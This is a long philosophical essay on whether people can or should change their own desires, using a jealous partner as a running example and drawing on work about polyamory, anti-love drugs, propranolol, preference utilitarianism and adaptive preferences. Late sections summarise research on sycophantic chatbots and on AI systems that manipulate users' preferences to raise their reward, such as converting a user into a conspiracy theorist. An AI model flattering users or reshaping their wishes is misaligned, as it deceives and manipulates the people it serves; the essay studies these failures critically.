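The blogger expected several small wishes to be easier to deal with than one large one, so she began by asking what she liked about monogamy. She found four things she could keep if her boyfriend agreed, and he accepted them all. She wanted to be his top romantic priority. She wanted to marry one day, and for them to have children together and with no one else. She also wanted to be able to get his attention whenever she needed it, even if she rarely did, and to be very careful about sexually transmitted infections.

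Part of what remained was really her hatred of people breaking rules, since her earlier relationships had all had a rule against seeing anyone else. She found that she didn't mind a relationship that had different rules from the start. That left very little in her way. She reckoned that being someone's top priority gave her 95% of what she wanted from being their only partner.

Next the blogger imagined herself without that last bit of monogamy. In this imagined life, she was dating her old boyfriend, living near her friends in the San Francisco Bay Area, and going out with people who would never have suited her as an only partner. She was tempted to see the change as a noble sacrifice for love, but she thought selfish benefits would motivate her better. The life at first seemed to belong to another universe, then became a pleasant fantasy, and finally looked like a sensible plan.

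She then answered each remaining objection. She had thought of a self-contained couple as beautiful, so she cultivated a taste that made polyamory seem prettier. She feared losing her boyfriend to another woman, but decided that this would be no worse than losing him because he was dissatisfied, and that insisting on monogamy would hardly make him more likely to stay. Some people would refuse to date anyone who had ever been polyamorous, but she couldn't think of any she wanted to date. She also resented having to change herself when the world could have suited her as she was, but she rolled her eyes at this and reminded herself of earlier changes she didn't regret. Finally, she asked what exclusivity would add to being his top priority, and she stopped wanting it.

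She believed she could undo the change, and said she would if her boyfriend ever wanted monogamy. By the time she wrote about it, she had watched him kiss another woman without feeling any jealousy.

Some of her answers are better arguments than others. Her fear of losing him includes a prediction, so it made sense to ask whether monogamy would make losing him less likely. But the wish for exclusivity is only a want, and she could equally have asked what this boyfriend added that a similar man wouldn't. She was doing all this because she wanted him, so she gave up one arbitrary preference to satisfy another. That was reasonable if she cared about him more than about exclusivity, but her question probably weakened the wish without showing that anything was wrong with it.

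Ana would have trouble with the last step. She may already be her partner's top priority, so that she has the 95% and is miserable about the other 5%. Breaking her wish into parts might still help. If some of her distress is a fear that he, like her father, won't come back, a text message at ten o'clock might relieve it.

### Hidden jealousy

This is one person's report, written while things were going well. The blogger warned that her monogamous inclinations had been weak to begin with and that other people's brains might not work like hers. People who tried something similar and failed are also less likely to write about it.

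One reader told a similar story with a harsher method. When a woman he liked slept with someone else, he could make himself feel happy for her, but he still felt jealous. He used indignation against the jealousy, training himself to see a jealous man as less progressive and less self-controlled than he wanted to be, and the feeling faded within a couple of weeks. He had also once tried to make himself bisexual and failed completely.

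Another reader thought that many people who believe they can be polyamorous aren't honest with themselves. When their partner starts seeing someone else, they feel very jealous but don't like to admit it, because polyamorous people aren't supposed to be jealous. This is a serious problem for the method based on indignation. Someone who has learned to despise jealousy has a strong motive not to notice it, so his report that it has gone is less reliable than one from someone who felt free to complain. The blogger's method is safer in this respect, because she began by asking her boyfriend for things.

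*Polyamory Is Boring* (2013), a post from the blog Slate Star Codex, describes a change that took much less effort. It contrasts stories of valiantly overcoming a natural tendency with its writer's own experience. The writer moved to Berkeley and met so many perfectly normal polyamorous people that they no longer seemed like a separate category. If surroundings can change people's attitudes this easily, they may also change people who never decided to change.

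Another objection was that someone who is monogamous by nature couldn't become polyamorous without changing what they value in relationships. The blogger would presumably agree, since that was her aim. She replaced a desire as well as removing a pain. But people can take the first step without taking the others. At sixteen, one reader and a partner listed what monogamy would give them and how much they valued it. They were happy to be monogamous as long as they had chosen it, and they were still together twenty-three years later.

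### Drugs for falling out of love

Arguing with yourself won't work for everyone. *If I Could Just Stop Loving You* (Earp, Wudarczyk and colleagues, 2013) discusses "anti-love biotechnology", meaning drugs and other treatments that might weaken lust, attraction or attachment. The paper is mainly about love that puts people in danger. Its central example is Bonnie, a Canadian woman whose husband beat her repeatedly. Part of her wanted to leave, but whenever he wept and apologised she fell in love with him again.

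They think a drug that ended her love would be easiest to justify under four conditions:

1. The love is clearly harmful and has to end one way or another.
2. The person would want the treatment, so nobody is forcing it on her.
3. It helps her follow her higher-order goals instead of the feelings that get in their way.
4. She may be psychologically unable to overcome those feelings without it.

Earp and colleagues have doubts about the fourth condition. They would usually try ordinary methods first, such as avoiding the person, deleting their emails or dwelling on their faults, because these are probably safer and leave more room to learn from what went wrong. But they ask whether someone must refuse the drug merely because they could get over a harmful love without it, if that would mean long and severe suffering that seemed to teach them nothing. They don't say exactly how much suffering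 would justify taking the drug, but they think Bonnie would have been justified long before the worst of the violence.

Ana doesn't meet the first condition, because her love isn't harmful and doesn't need to end. We could apply the conditions to her jealousy instead. It hurts her, but it doesn't have to change, since her partner could bring her along on Thursdays. The drug would serve her higher-order goals only if she hates being jealous. She also hasn't tried many other remedies yet.

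A drug that ended Bonnie's love would help her leave a violent man, whereas a drug that stopped her minding the violence would help him continue. A drug for Ana's jealousy is more like the second, because it leaves in place whatever upset her. It could still be a good idea, since having dinner with a friend is nothing like beating your wife. But Ana has to decide whether the dinners are acceptable before she can decide whether her distress is the problem.

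Some evidence from animals also suggests that a drug for jealousy might weaken love. Prairie voles form lasting pairs, and the males drive rivals away. Earp and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers injected a dopamine-blocking drug into a small area of paired males' brains. The males stopped guarding their mates, but they also became more receptive to new females. This suggests that guarding and attachment depend partly on the same brain mechanisms, at least in voles. Earp and colleagues knew of no study that had measured such a drug's effect on romantic attachment in adult humans.

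Some drugs already affect people's feelings for one another, but crudely. In one group of patients taking SSRIs, a common type of antidepressant, 80% reported being less able to cry, worry, get angry or care about other people's feelings. An SSRI might make Ana worry less on Thursdays, but it might also make her care less when her partner came home upset.

### Five sessions with a beta-blocker

One drug treatment for romantic pain has reached a clinical trial. In *Treatment of adjustment disorder stemming from romantic betrayal using memory reactivation*, Lonergan, Saumier and colleagues (2022) gave people propranolol, a beta-blocker long used to slow the heart and lower blood pressure. The treatment relies on the theory that recalling an emotional memory may make it briefly unstable, so that the brain has to store it again. Propranolol blocks some effects of stress hormones, and researchers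 hope the brain will then store the memory with less emotional force.

The 61 participants had all experienced infidelity, deception or sudden abandonment in a committed relationship, on average nearly four years earlier. Their distress was severe enough for a diagnosis of adjustment disorder, an unusually strong reaction to a stressful event. After four weeks on a waiting list, they had five weekly sessions of about 25 minutes, taking propranolol an hour before each. In the first session they wrote a page about the worst part of the betrayal, in the present tense, including five physical sensations such as nausea or trembling. In each later session they read the page aloud once.

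The researchers measured distress with a questionnaire about intrusive thoughts, avoidance and being constantly on edge. Scores run from 0 to 88, and 33 is a common threshold for possible post-traumatic stress disorder. The average score was about 51 before and after four weeks of waiting. Among the 48 people who finished the treatment, it fell from about 51 to 18. Forty-one of them improved by at least 15 points, compared with five of 55 during the waiting period. Four months later, the average was still about 19 among the 35 people the researchers could follow up.

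These improvements are large, and time alone probably doesn't explain them, given how long people had been suffering. But everyone received propranolol, so the trial can't show that the drug made the difference. Writing about the betrayal, reading it to a sympathetic listener and expecting to get better could all have helped. People on a waiting list may also put off recovering until their treatment starts. Lonergan and colleagues point to an earlier trial by some of the same researchers, in which people with post-traumatic stress disorder did better with propranolol than with a placebo. That supports the drug, but in a different condition. Futurism reports that at least one review combining several studies found the evidence for the method unconvincing. Alain Brunet, one of the researchers, has trademarked the treatment and charges for training in it.

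The trial aimed to reduce the memory's emotional force without erasing the memory. Big Think's *This drug can lessen the emotional pain of traumatic memories* mentions that people often compare the trial to *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind*, a film in which a separated couple have their memories of each other erased. Someone who finished the sessions would still know that her husband had lied to her, and could still think he had behaved badly. The questionnaire didn't cover people's judgement of the betrayal, so the trial doesn't show whether it softened along with their distress.

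The trial also didn't test a treatment for jealousy within a relationship. About two-thirds of the participants were single, and the event that had hurt them was over. Ana's partner hasn't betrayed her, and he goes out every week. If the method could help her, the best memory to work on might be the Thursday when her father didn't come home. She might then stop dreading the sound of the door but still want to be her partner's only love.

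### Partners made to order

Instead of changing herself, Ana might look for a partner who never made her jealous. If she could order one, she wouldn't need to compromise with anyone. In *Interpersonal Entanglement*, Yudkowsky argues against ordering artificial partners that behave like lovers but aren't conscious. He leaves aside conscious partners, because creating somebody to please you raises further ethical problems.

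Yudkowsky starts from the claim that love may be the most complicated thing people do. It can involve everything that goes into being kind to relatives, bargaining with allies and outwitting enemies. Sympathy complicates it further, because each person is affected by what the other feels. If someone moves the pleasure of love to a partner without a mind, only one mind is left in the relationship. Yudkowsky thinks this would make human life simpler and more sterile, as would losing boredom or sympathy.

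Yudkowsky acknowledges that the present situation isn't good. Evolution shaped men and women to need each other for having children, but not to make each other happy. He points out that a graph of how often men want sex wouldn't match the same graph for women. Any one person might find an ideal partner if nobody else were looking, but most people can't all do so at once. In one possible future, which Yudkowsky finds "kind of sad", men retreat to artificial women and women to artificial men, until the sexes settle opposite sides of the galaxy.

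He would rather make a few small changes to the behaviour or desires of both sexes. He is willing to bet that these could remove 90% of the needless frustration for large numbers of people, while leaving them the interest of loving someone who isn't tailored to their wishes. The figure is a guess, but a simple example shows an advantage of making small changes on both sides.

Suppose Ben wants sex four times a week and his girlfriend wants it twice. Suppose also that the burden of changing a desire is the square of the size of the change, because a small adjustment is easy and a large one makes someone a noticeably different person. If she does all the changing, the total burden is 2² = 4, but if each of them moves by one, it is 1² + 1² = 2.

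Now say that any change is three times as hard for Ben. The lowest total comes from her moving by 1.5 and him by 0.5:

1.5² + 3 × 0.5² = 3

This is still less than the burden of 4 if she did all the changing. But the result depends on the burden rising steeply as a person changes more. If the only way to change were a pill with the same side effects at any dose, the total burden would be smaller if only one of them took it, and they would have to find another way to be fair.

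A reader of the essay thought that Yudkowsky had imagined artificial partners who were too easy to please. A chess computer has no mind, but it plays to win, and the best human player might find it a more interesting opponent than any person. A well-designed partner could likewise be difficult and surprising. This is a good reply to the claim that life would become simpler, but a weaker one to the point about sympathy, because nobody would be there to share Ana's pleasure or suffer when she was unkind. Another reader similarly said that the chess player would still miss out on games with actual friends.

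Yudkowsky answered that someone with an artificial partner must either deceive himself into caring about a person who doesn't exist or change what he cares about. But people who have nobody may not be able to find a rich and complicated love instead, and one reader asked which was worse for them, a lover without a mind or no lover at all. Yudkowsky's argument doesn't settle that question, and it is strongest when applied to people who could have a human partner but choose an artificial one because it's easier.

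He also admits that he may be prejudiced. He would like humanity to stay together for now, but he can't show that anyone who doesn't share this wish should be bound by it. His reason for Ana to stay with a partner who sometimes goes out on Thursdays therefore applies only if she values being involved with another mind. Otherwise, he can only express his own sadness.

### A confidant who always agrees

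Chatbots can affect how couples get on even when they aren't anyone's lover. People already discuss their quarrels with chatbots, which can be sycophantic, flattering users and taking their side. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Cheng and colleagues compared sycophantic chatbots with ones that weren't, and asked people how willing they were to try to repair a conflict. Willingness was 28% lower with the sycophantic chatbot in a study of hypothetical chats and 10% lower in a study of live ones. The sycophantic replies were also less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view, which may partly explain the difference.

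Participants nevertheless rated the flattering replies as better, trusted the chatbot more and said they were more likely to use it again. The experiments measured what people said they would do, not whether they later apologised, and the effect was smaller in live chats, which is a reason for some caution about the size of the problem. Still, flattering chatbots currently fit Yudkowsky's worry better than artificial lovers do. Such a chatbot might tell Ana that any decent man would stay at home on Thursdays, and tell her partner that her jealousy was childish. Both would feel better without being any closer to deciding what to do.

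### Who pays for a feeling

So far, only Ana has suffered from her jealousy. She is miserable on Thursdays, but her partner still goes out. If she phoned him every twenty minutes, demanded his passwords and hid his car keys, he would suffer too, though her jealousy might be no stronger than before.

He can demand that she stop doing these things, as Mill would agree, without demanding that she feel differently. But if Ana has tried to stop and can't while the feeling is so strong, the harm to him gives her a good reason to weaken it, even if she would have liked to keep it. This reason holds whether the jealousy is accidental, fitting or part of her love, but only if the drug makes her behave better. It doesn't give anyone a right to drug her without her consent, though he can leave if she refuses to change.

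Ana can object to the dinners without controlling her partner. She can tell him that they hurt her, ask to come along, or say that she can't stay with him if they continue. He may dislike all of these, but he can still answer freely. If he treated every complaint as an attempt to control him, she would have no way to influence an arrangement that affects them both.

Pressure can also run the other way. The reader who complained about hidden jealousy had met polyamorous people who treated monogamous ones as immature or morally inferior. A partner who says this to Ana is using the method based on indignation, but directing his own indignation at her feeling. She might stop mentioning Thursdays without becoming any less jealous. The blogger's method carries a related risk, because the resentment she dealt with by rolling her eyes might have been a warning that it was unfair for her to do the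 changing. Her deal was probably fair, since her boyfriend accepted her conditions and she could have stayed single, whereas Ana would be risking ten years with someone she loves.

Drugs could make such pressure more effective. Earp and colleagues cite a newspaper report that Orthodox Jewish religious students in Israel had been given psychiatric drugs to suppress sexual feelings, at the request of rabbis and marriage counsellors. They also discuss gay people who want to stop being attracted to their own sex because their religion condemns it. They think the harm comes from the prejudice and not from the love, so others should fight the prejudice and may try to talk the person out of treatment. They would forbid any such treatment of children. But they believe respect for autonomy means that a competent adult who still wants it after careful thought should be allowed to decide.

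Patheos' *Designing Emotional Contraception* objects that a voluntary choice may be less free than it looks. In most of Earp and colleagues' examples, the person in love wouldn't want the drug at first, so the decision would often come after friends, family and society had decided it was time to intervene. The objection has some force, but even when no drugs are involved, friends press people to leave violent partners, and they are often right to. Whether the pressure is acceptable depends partly on whose interests it serves. Bonnie's friends would gain little from her leaving, whereas Ana's partner could have his Thursdays without feeling guilty if she took the drug. A later chapter, *Chemical Breakups*, recommends combining such drugs with psychological and social support, which for Ana could include seeing a counsellor without her partner.

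She could also point out that if a pill could end her jealousy, another could presumably end his fondness for the woman he used to love, and Thursdays would be just as peaceful. Earp and colleagues list love for someone other than one's spouse among the kinds of love that people might want to treat, so this idea is closer to their proposal than a drug for jealousy is. He would probably say that his friendship is a good part of his life and he doesn't want to lose it. He might add that the friendship gives two people pleasure, while the jealousy gives nobody any. If Ana hates being jealous, that is a fair reason for her to take her pill before he takes his. But if she thinks of her jealousy as part of loving him, each of them is asking the other to give up an attachment.

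## Satisfying people by changing what they want

Ana and her partner could try to settle whose attachment should give way by adding up the strengths of the wishes each option satisfies, counting unsatisfied wishes as zero. Suppose her wish to be his only love has a strength of 5, and his wish to keep his Thursday evenings has a strength of 3. If he ends the evenings, only her wish is satisfied, so the total is 5. If a drug deletes her wish and he keeps the evenings, the total is 3. On these figures, he should end the evenings.

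A drug could go further and replace Ana's wish with a new one, of strength 10, for the evenings to continue. He would go out, they would both have what they wanted, and the total would be 13 by the desires Ana would then have. By her original desires, the total would be only 3, the same as without a drug, because he would enjoy his evening but she still wouldn't be his only love.

The strength of 10 was arbitrary. If the new wish has strength *s*, the drug scores *s* + 3 by Ana's later desires, so it beats ending the evenings whenever *s* is more than 2. At a strength of 1,000, the drug scores 1,003, while ending the evenings still scores 5. The drug's score by later desires therefore has no upper limit, unless there is a limit to how strongly a brain can want something.

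### Two ways to close a gap

The drug scores so well because we can satisfy a wish either by changing the world or by changing the wish. Zinke's *Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)* applies this point to preference utilitarianism, the view that we should do whatever satisfies preferences most. Its supporters usually assume that they should change the world. If a man is starving, they would give him food, not a wish to die. But if satisfied preferences are all that matters, it makes no difference whether we change the world or the preference.

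Smoothing and wireheading both change the person rather than her situation. An electrode gives Ana the pleasure of getting something without her getting it, while the second drug gives her a wish that the world already satisfies. Both raise the score without changing how her partner spends Thursdays.

That similarity doesn't make every change of preference suspect. Zinke imagines a teenage daughter who longs to be a pop star but has a terrible voice that singing lessons can't fix. Her parents would do well to interest her in something else, such as painting or sport. Zinke also imagines a couple who can afford only one honeymoon, but one wants the sea and the other wants the mountains. They won't both be satisfied unless one of them comes to want something different.

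The method becomes a problem when we apply it to everything. Zinke describes a "preference adjustment machine" that deletes all of a person's unsatisfied preferences and creates the strongest possible preferences for whatever is true. If the number of fish in the Amazon is even, the person will passionately want it to be even. Everyone in the machine is as satisfied as possible, without anyone having to do anything about hunger or loneliness.

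Zinke suggests a rule that would keep us out of the machine, which is that we should satisfy people's actual preferences first and change them only when satisfying them is impossible. This rule handles the pop star case well. It helps Ana less because her case is like the honeymoon. She and her partner can't both have what they want, so the rule allows a change but doesn't settle who should make it. Zinke also doubts that a preference utilitarian can justify the rule. The natural reason for putting actual preferences first is that people should shape their own wants, and this is a value beyond satisfaction.

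Another way to avoid this problem is to stop counting the satisfaction of new preferences as a benefit. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Hedonistic vs. Preference Utilitarianism* (2006) discusses whether giving everybody an extra preference that 2 + 2 = 4 would do any good. It would if what matters is that people have satisfied preferences, but not if what matters is achieving what they already want. The philosopher Christoph Fehige took a view of the second kind, which he called anti-frustrationism. He thought we ought to satisfy the preferences people have, but have no duty to create people with satisfied preferences.

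On Fehige's view, we can score Ana's options by subtracting the strength of each unmet wish and adding nothing for wishes that are met. Doing nothing scores −5 and ending the evenings scores −3. Giving her the new wish scores 0 however strong it is, so nobody has a reason to make it stronger. But deleting her old wish also scores 0, the best possible score, and so would wanting nothing at all. Although the view removes the incentive to add desires, it makes a very strong case for taking them away. To avoid this, we would have to keep counting Ana's old wish after she no longer has it.

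### An addiction that costs nothing

In *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, an appendix to *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) calls a theory "summative" if it adds up someone's fulfilled desires and subtracts the unfulfilled ones. By that count, ending Ana's evenings scores 5 − 3 = 2 and deleting her wish scores 3. So which option ranks higher depends on whether an unmet wish is bad or only the absence of something good.

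Parfit had a more general objection. He imagined telling someone who accepts a summative theory that he would improve their life by injecting them with an addictive drug. They would then wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for another injection. The desire would be neither pleasant nor painful unless it went unfulfilled for an hour, when it would become very painful. Parfit would prevent this by supplying all the drug they needed. The injections wouldn't feel like anything, and the rest of each day would be the same as before.

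Most people would rather not have this addiction and would always slightly regret having it. If the regret has a strength of 2 each day and the morning desire a strength of 30, each day adds 28 to the total, which comes to about 409,000 over forty years. A summative theorist has to call this a great benefit, but it is hard to see what is good about it.

Parfit showed that we can't solve this problem by ignoring every desire a person would rather not have. Someone in agony intensely wants it to stop, and would much rather not have that desire, since without it they wouldn't be in agony. If we ignored the desire, we would have to say that great pain isn't bad for them.

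Parfit preferred to count only "global" preferences, which are about a whole life or a whole part of one. The addict wants a life without the addiction, both before it starts and afterwards, and has already taken the morning desires into account in forming that preference. Parfit thought this also gave the right answer when comparing lives of different lengths. He could have fifty wonderful years, or a life that went on indefinitely and was always barely worth living. Enough barely good days would add up to more than the fifty years, but he would prefer the fifty years and thought they would make the better life.

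This deals with Parfit's drug because the addict never comes to approve of taking it. But Ana might approve of hers, since a drug that changed her wish about Thursdays could also make her glad, looking back over her whole life, that she had taken it. Parfit discussed a milder case, in which he can stay at home with *King Lear* or go to a party and will be glad of whichever he chooses. He thought we should compare how glad he would be in each case, so if he would be very glad to have read the play and only mildly glad to have gone to the party, reading gives him the better evening. That seems right for an evening out. Applied to Ana, it means that taking a drug could count as better for her if it made her glad enough, and the score again has no upper limit.

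In *An Opinionated Guide to "What Makes Someone's Life Go Best"*, Heathwood imagines an eccentric billionaire offering you a new city, a new career and new friends, none of which appeals to you. If you accept, you can never go home or see your family again, but you will get a "complacency pill" that gradually makes you want everything in your new life and stop missing the old one. Your present life is fine, with ups and downs and some unfulfilled desires. If we judge each life by the desires you would have while living it, the new one could easily count as better.

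We could instead judge both lives by the desires you actually have, and then you should refuse. But this brings back Parfit's difficulty about the party. If Ana refuses her drug, refusing was better for her by her actual desires, but if she takes it, taking it was better. Each choice would be better than the other, which is impossible. Heathwood has defended judging each life by the desires within it, though he thinks the pill may attract some people to the alternative. The contradiction matters less to Ana while she is deciding, since she has only one set of desires to consult. But if a friend asks her a year later whether the drug was good for her, she still has no answer.

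### Tom and Ruth

A rule that Ana should trust the desires she has before any change has trouble with cases like Tom's. Tom washes his hands sixty times a day, thinks everyone else is filthy, approves of his own habits and doesn't want treatment. His sister eventually talks him into it, and a year later he is delighted to be rid of the compulsion. Yet he is worse off according to the desires he had before treatment. Young children are an even clearer problem for the rule. jefftk imagines one who sits in front of a fire, points at a hot coal and insists on having it. He adds that a foetus has no preferences at all, although its mother's drinking can still harm the person it will become.

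Defenders of earlier desires can answer that we should consult what someone would have wanted if they had known more. The Center on Long-Term Risk essay uses the example of a boy who wants to be a palaeontologist and grows up to do something else. His wish was probably a mistaken prediction of what he would enjoy, so his adult self hasn't betrayed him. The same answer works for the coal example. It may not work for Tom, who might know exactly how he would feel after treatment and be disgusted at the thought of becoming someone who didn't mind germs. The essay also concedes that different ways of working out what a better-informed person would want can give quite different answers.

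If we trust later desires instead, we judge Tom's case correctly but not Ruth's. Ruth's husband takes her wages and forbids her to see her friends. At first she is furious, but after ten years she no longer wants money or company and tells people that she is content. Judged by her later desires, she is better off than if she had stayed angry. The economist Amartya Sen objected to measuring welfare by desires for a similar reason, which is that people who have long gone without often come to want only what they can get.

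Counting both sets of desires doesn't help much. If we add them together, the later desires can win by being stronger or lasting longer. The Center on Long-Term Risk essay proposes giving a preference more weight the longer someone holds it, and accepts that this might favour the elderly over the young. Ruth may spend three years wanting to leave and thirty content to stay, so under that proposal her husband only has to wait until her contentment outweighs her wish to leave. Requiring both sets to approve of a change before anyone makes it would protect Ruth, but it would also leave Tom at the sink.

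Second-order preferences seem more promising because they explain what is wrong in Parfit's case. The same essay suggests that people who want something without liking it, such as many drug addicts, usually wish they didn't want it. But Tom approved of his washing, and Ruth, who used to think she was right to be furious, may now think that a good wife shouldn't want to go out. Whoever changes what someone wants can also change how that person feels about wanting it. Zinke thinks a preference utilitarian would have to recommend doing so, starting with the highest-order preference and working down, so that no change violates a preference. A person might have a preference that nobody interfere with this very preference, and removing it would then violate it. But Zinke points out that enough satisfaction elsewhere could outweigh the violation.

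None of these rules distinguishes Tom's case from Ruth's, because both people objected to the change beforehand, stood by their objection, and are now glad of the change. Yet most people would congratulate Tom's sister and want to call the police on Ruth's husband, so the difference must be in something other than who approved and when.

### Sour grapes

In his 1983 book *Sour Grapes*, the philosopher Jon Elster discussed adaptive preferences, which change to match what a person can get. The title refers to the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they were sour. Elster thought adaptive preferences undermined the utilitarian habit of judging a society by how well it satisfies people's wants, since people may stop wanting something because they can't have it.

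On Elster's account, the fox's preference changes through a process that the fox neither chooses nor notices. He contrasted this with deliberately shaping one's own character, as a Stoic or a Buddhist might. The blogger who took her monogamy apart wish by wish was changing herself deliberately. Ruth is much closer to the fox, because she stopped wanting friends when she couldn't have them, without ever deciding to.

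Elster's contrast explains Ruth's case, but it would also count against many harmless changes. Suppose a keen runner ruins his knee and takes up swimming because it is all he can do. After two years he loves it and finds running dull. His preference has adapted to his options without his planning it, just as the fox's did, yet it would be absurd to deny that he likes swimming.

Donald Bruckner defended people like the swimmer in his 2009 paper "In Defense of Adaptive Preferences". He argued that many adaptive preferences are rational and worth pursuing, and that we can tell these from the bad ones by whether the person endorses them. The swimmer can look at how he came to love swimming and be happy to carry on, while the fox would probably be embarrassed to learn why he stopped wanting grapes. For Bruckner, an accidental or convenient beginning needn't discredit a preference, much as Ana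 still loves nursing even though the course she wanted was full.

Ruth is the difficult case for Bruckner, because she might endorse her preferences too. Her husband has had ten years to shape how she thinks about them. It seems fair to say that real endorsement requires her to reflect with her own money and a friend to talk to, but even then she might say that she was content.

What Ruth should want and what her husband owes her are separate questions. He owes her the wages whether or not she minds losing them, so her contentment doesn't excuse him. The runner's case is different, because nobody owes the runner a new knee. We can give Ruth back her money and her freedom without telling her that her present wishes are false. She may still choose to stay at home, but her husband would no longer be the reason.

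Ana could use a similar check. Suppose she asks her partner every week to stay in on Thursdays, he always refuses, and after a year she finds that she doesn't care. She may have grown used to his going out, or she may have given up hoping. If he now offered to stay in and she didn't mind either way, that would be good evidence that she had grown used to it, whereas bursting into tears would suggest that she had given up hoping.

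### Eight ways to serve someone who changes

Computer scientists face the same question when they build systems meant to follow people's wishes. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) begins with Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later requests for fast food. Later she tells it to forget all that and order a burger. If its designers had trained the assistant to make her as satisfied as possible in the future, it might have learned that soothing her worries about her health worked better than encouraging her to eat vegetables. Alice would then eat badly and feel satisfied with her diet.

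The usual mathematical model of such a system contains a set of situations, a set of actions and a reward function that scores each step from one situation to the next. The system looks for the plan with the highest expected total score. Carroll and colleagues add a "cognitive state", written θ, meaning anything that affects how a person judges a step, including moods, beliefs and preferences. Each θ has its own reward function, and the system's actions can change θ. Two versions of Ana can then score the same Thursday differently, and the designers have to decide whose score to use.

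The main example is Bob, whom a system can turn into a conspiracy theorist by showing him conspiracy material. Bob now rates being shown this material at −100, but he would rate it at +100 once converted. If the system adds up Bob's ratings at each moment, the first showing lowers the total by 100 and the second brings it back to zero. The total is positive from the third showing onwards, so the system will convert him whenever it plans more than two steps ahead.

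They also prove a more general result for simple cases in which a person has two possible cognitive states, the effects of actions are certain, and the change from one state to the other can't be undone. If the person's average score after the change would be higher than the best possible average without it, a system that maximises moment-to-moment scores and looks far enough ahead will always make the change. For example, if a drug gave Ana one dreadful week worth −100 and then made every Thursday 2 points better, the gains would offset the loss after fifty Thursdays. A worse first week would take longer to offset, but a system that looked far enough ahead would still give her the drug.

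Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that designers might choose, and find a fault in every one.

| Objective | Whose judgement counts | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | The system converts Bob, who then enjoys it |
| Final reward | The person at the end, about everything that happened | Any influence is acceptable if it leaves an approving person |
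| Initial reward | The person at the start | The system holds people to wishes they would have outgrown |
| Natural shifts reward | The person they would have been at each moment without the system | People can't improve on how they would have developed anyway |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, with no effect on how their preferences develop | The system can often do nothing at all |
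| Myopic reward | The person at the very next step | The system offers clickbait, which people soon regret |
| Privileged reward | One version of the person, chosen as correct | Somebody has to choose it |
| ParetoUD | Every version the person could become, each of whom must find the result at least as good as inaction | One dissatisfied version can block a change that helps the others |

Counting only initial wishes isn't safe, even though the system would gain nothing by creating new ones. In an example adapted from Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although it wouldn't make him happy. If his assistant encourages him, he becomes a poet and hates it, rating each further day as a poet at −10. A system that served his initial ambition would keep him writing forever. It would have changed what he wanted without aiming to, and would then ignore that change.

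The natural-shifts rule also has an odd consequence if we apply it to human helpers. Suppose Ana has mistaken the complacency pill for aspirin and is about to swallow it. If we leave her alone, she will soon be glad she took it. The rule is based on the desires she would have without our help, so it gives us no reason to warn her.

The last objective in the table comes closest to guaranteeing that a system harms nobody's wishes. It requires a plan to be at least as good as inaction by the standards of every person Ana could become. No other plan that meets this condition may be better for one of them without being worse for another. Her partner's text message at ten o'clock would probably pass, since it would comfort a jealous Ana and wouldn't bother a placid one. The rule also correctly rejects converting Bob. But it gives a veto to people who may never exist. If the right love songs could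 turn Ana into someone who treasured her jealousy, that possible Ana could block a drug that the real Ana badly wants to take. The rule would also let Tom as he was before treatment block his own cure.

These small, artificial examples prove that each objective can fail, but not that it often will. In them, the system is also assumed to know exactly what people want and how they would change. Some of the failures may already be familiar, though. Carroll and colleagues think that recommendation systems trained on clicks over time resemble the first objective in the table. They compare the second with a common way of training chatbots, in which people rate a reply after reading it. A chatbot trained this way can get high ratings by flattering people or hiding things from them.

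They also found that changing the story could change whether people thought the system was acting rightly, even when the numbers stayed the same. If Bob were a reluctant pupil and the system were teaching him to love reading, we could use the same −100 and +100, and many people would want the system to go ahead. So a formula that uses only how much each version of Bob approves can't distinguish education from indoctrination. They also list as a limitation that their model can't directly express a preference about changing one's preferences. Bob's dislike of becoming a conspiracy theorist appears only as a low score for what the system does to him.

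Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic, because people help one another reasonably well without a theory of whose preferences count. That is a good reason to look at what, besides approval, people notice in such cases.

### What makes a change like wireheading

They first consider whose standards justify the change. Ana's jealousy might fade after years of her partner coming home at half past ten. We can call that a good change without relying on the approval of her new, calmer self, because she always wanted to feel secure and has learned that he comes home. A drug can meet the same condition if she hates being jealous and chooses to take it. But the only reason to give her a wish of strength 1,000 for him to go out is the wish itself. An electrode is similar if the only reason to use it is that she won't want anyone to switch it off.

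This also separates Tom from Ruth. Tom didn't want to lose his compulsion, but if he had long wanted to keep his job and pick up his baby daughter without scrubbing first, the treatment served wishes he had before it began. Ruth's loss of interest in her friends served only her husband. The condition is harder to apply to children because they haven't yet formed the standards they could use to judge their upbringing, so their parents have to act partly on a guess about what they will care about.

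It also matters whether the person still responds to the world. *The Person As Input*, a post from the same community as Yudkowsky's essays, describes a cheat code that made the player invincible in the old video game *Doom*. The code was fun for about ten minutes, and then the game became a chore because nothing the player did mattered. When a player without the code sees a fireball, dodges it and feels relief, the relief depends on what happened and on who was playing. An electrode could produce fear followed by relief in anybody, whether or not there was a fireball. The post's objection does not extend to films or to virtual worlds full of other people, since viewers and players bring their own lives to them.

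One commenter objected that wireheading is itself an experience that people would want to go through, not a shortcut to the end of one. That is a fair criticism of the comparison with cheating, but it doesn't affect the point about responding. The test is how Ana's satisfaction would change if Thursday went differently. With her original wish, she gets 0 if her partner goes out and 5 if he stays in. With the new wish, she gets 10 if he goes out and 0 if he stays in. With either wish, she cares what he does. In Zinke's machine she would get 10 whatever happened, even if he were badly hurt, because her wishes would change to suit each event. The machine never acts on her pleasure directly, but like an electrode, it stops her satisfaction from depending on what happens.

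So Ana's new wish isn't wireheading, even though it can raise the score as high as anyone likes. The danger of a very strong version is that it would override her other aims. Suppose going to her sister's wedding is worth 20 to her. With a new wish of strength 10, she would still go, even if her partner missed a Thursday with his friend as a result. With a wish of strength 1,000, she would skip the wedding to drive him to dinner, and she would skip work and sleep as well. A drug that only removes her jealousy creates no such conflict, because nursing, her friends and her partner's safety would matter to her as much as they did before.

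Parfit's addict shows why we need to ask separately whether a new desire cuts someone off from the world, whether it takes over his days, and whether there was any reason to create it. Unlike Olds's rats, the addict still responds to the world, since he would be in agony if the supply ran out, and he spends his days as he always did. But the drug is pointless, because nothing he cared about beforehand gives anyone a reason to create the addiction.

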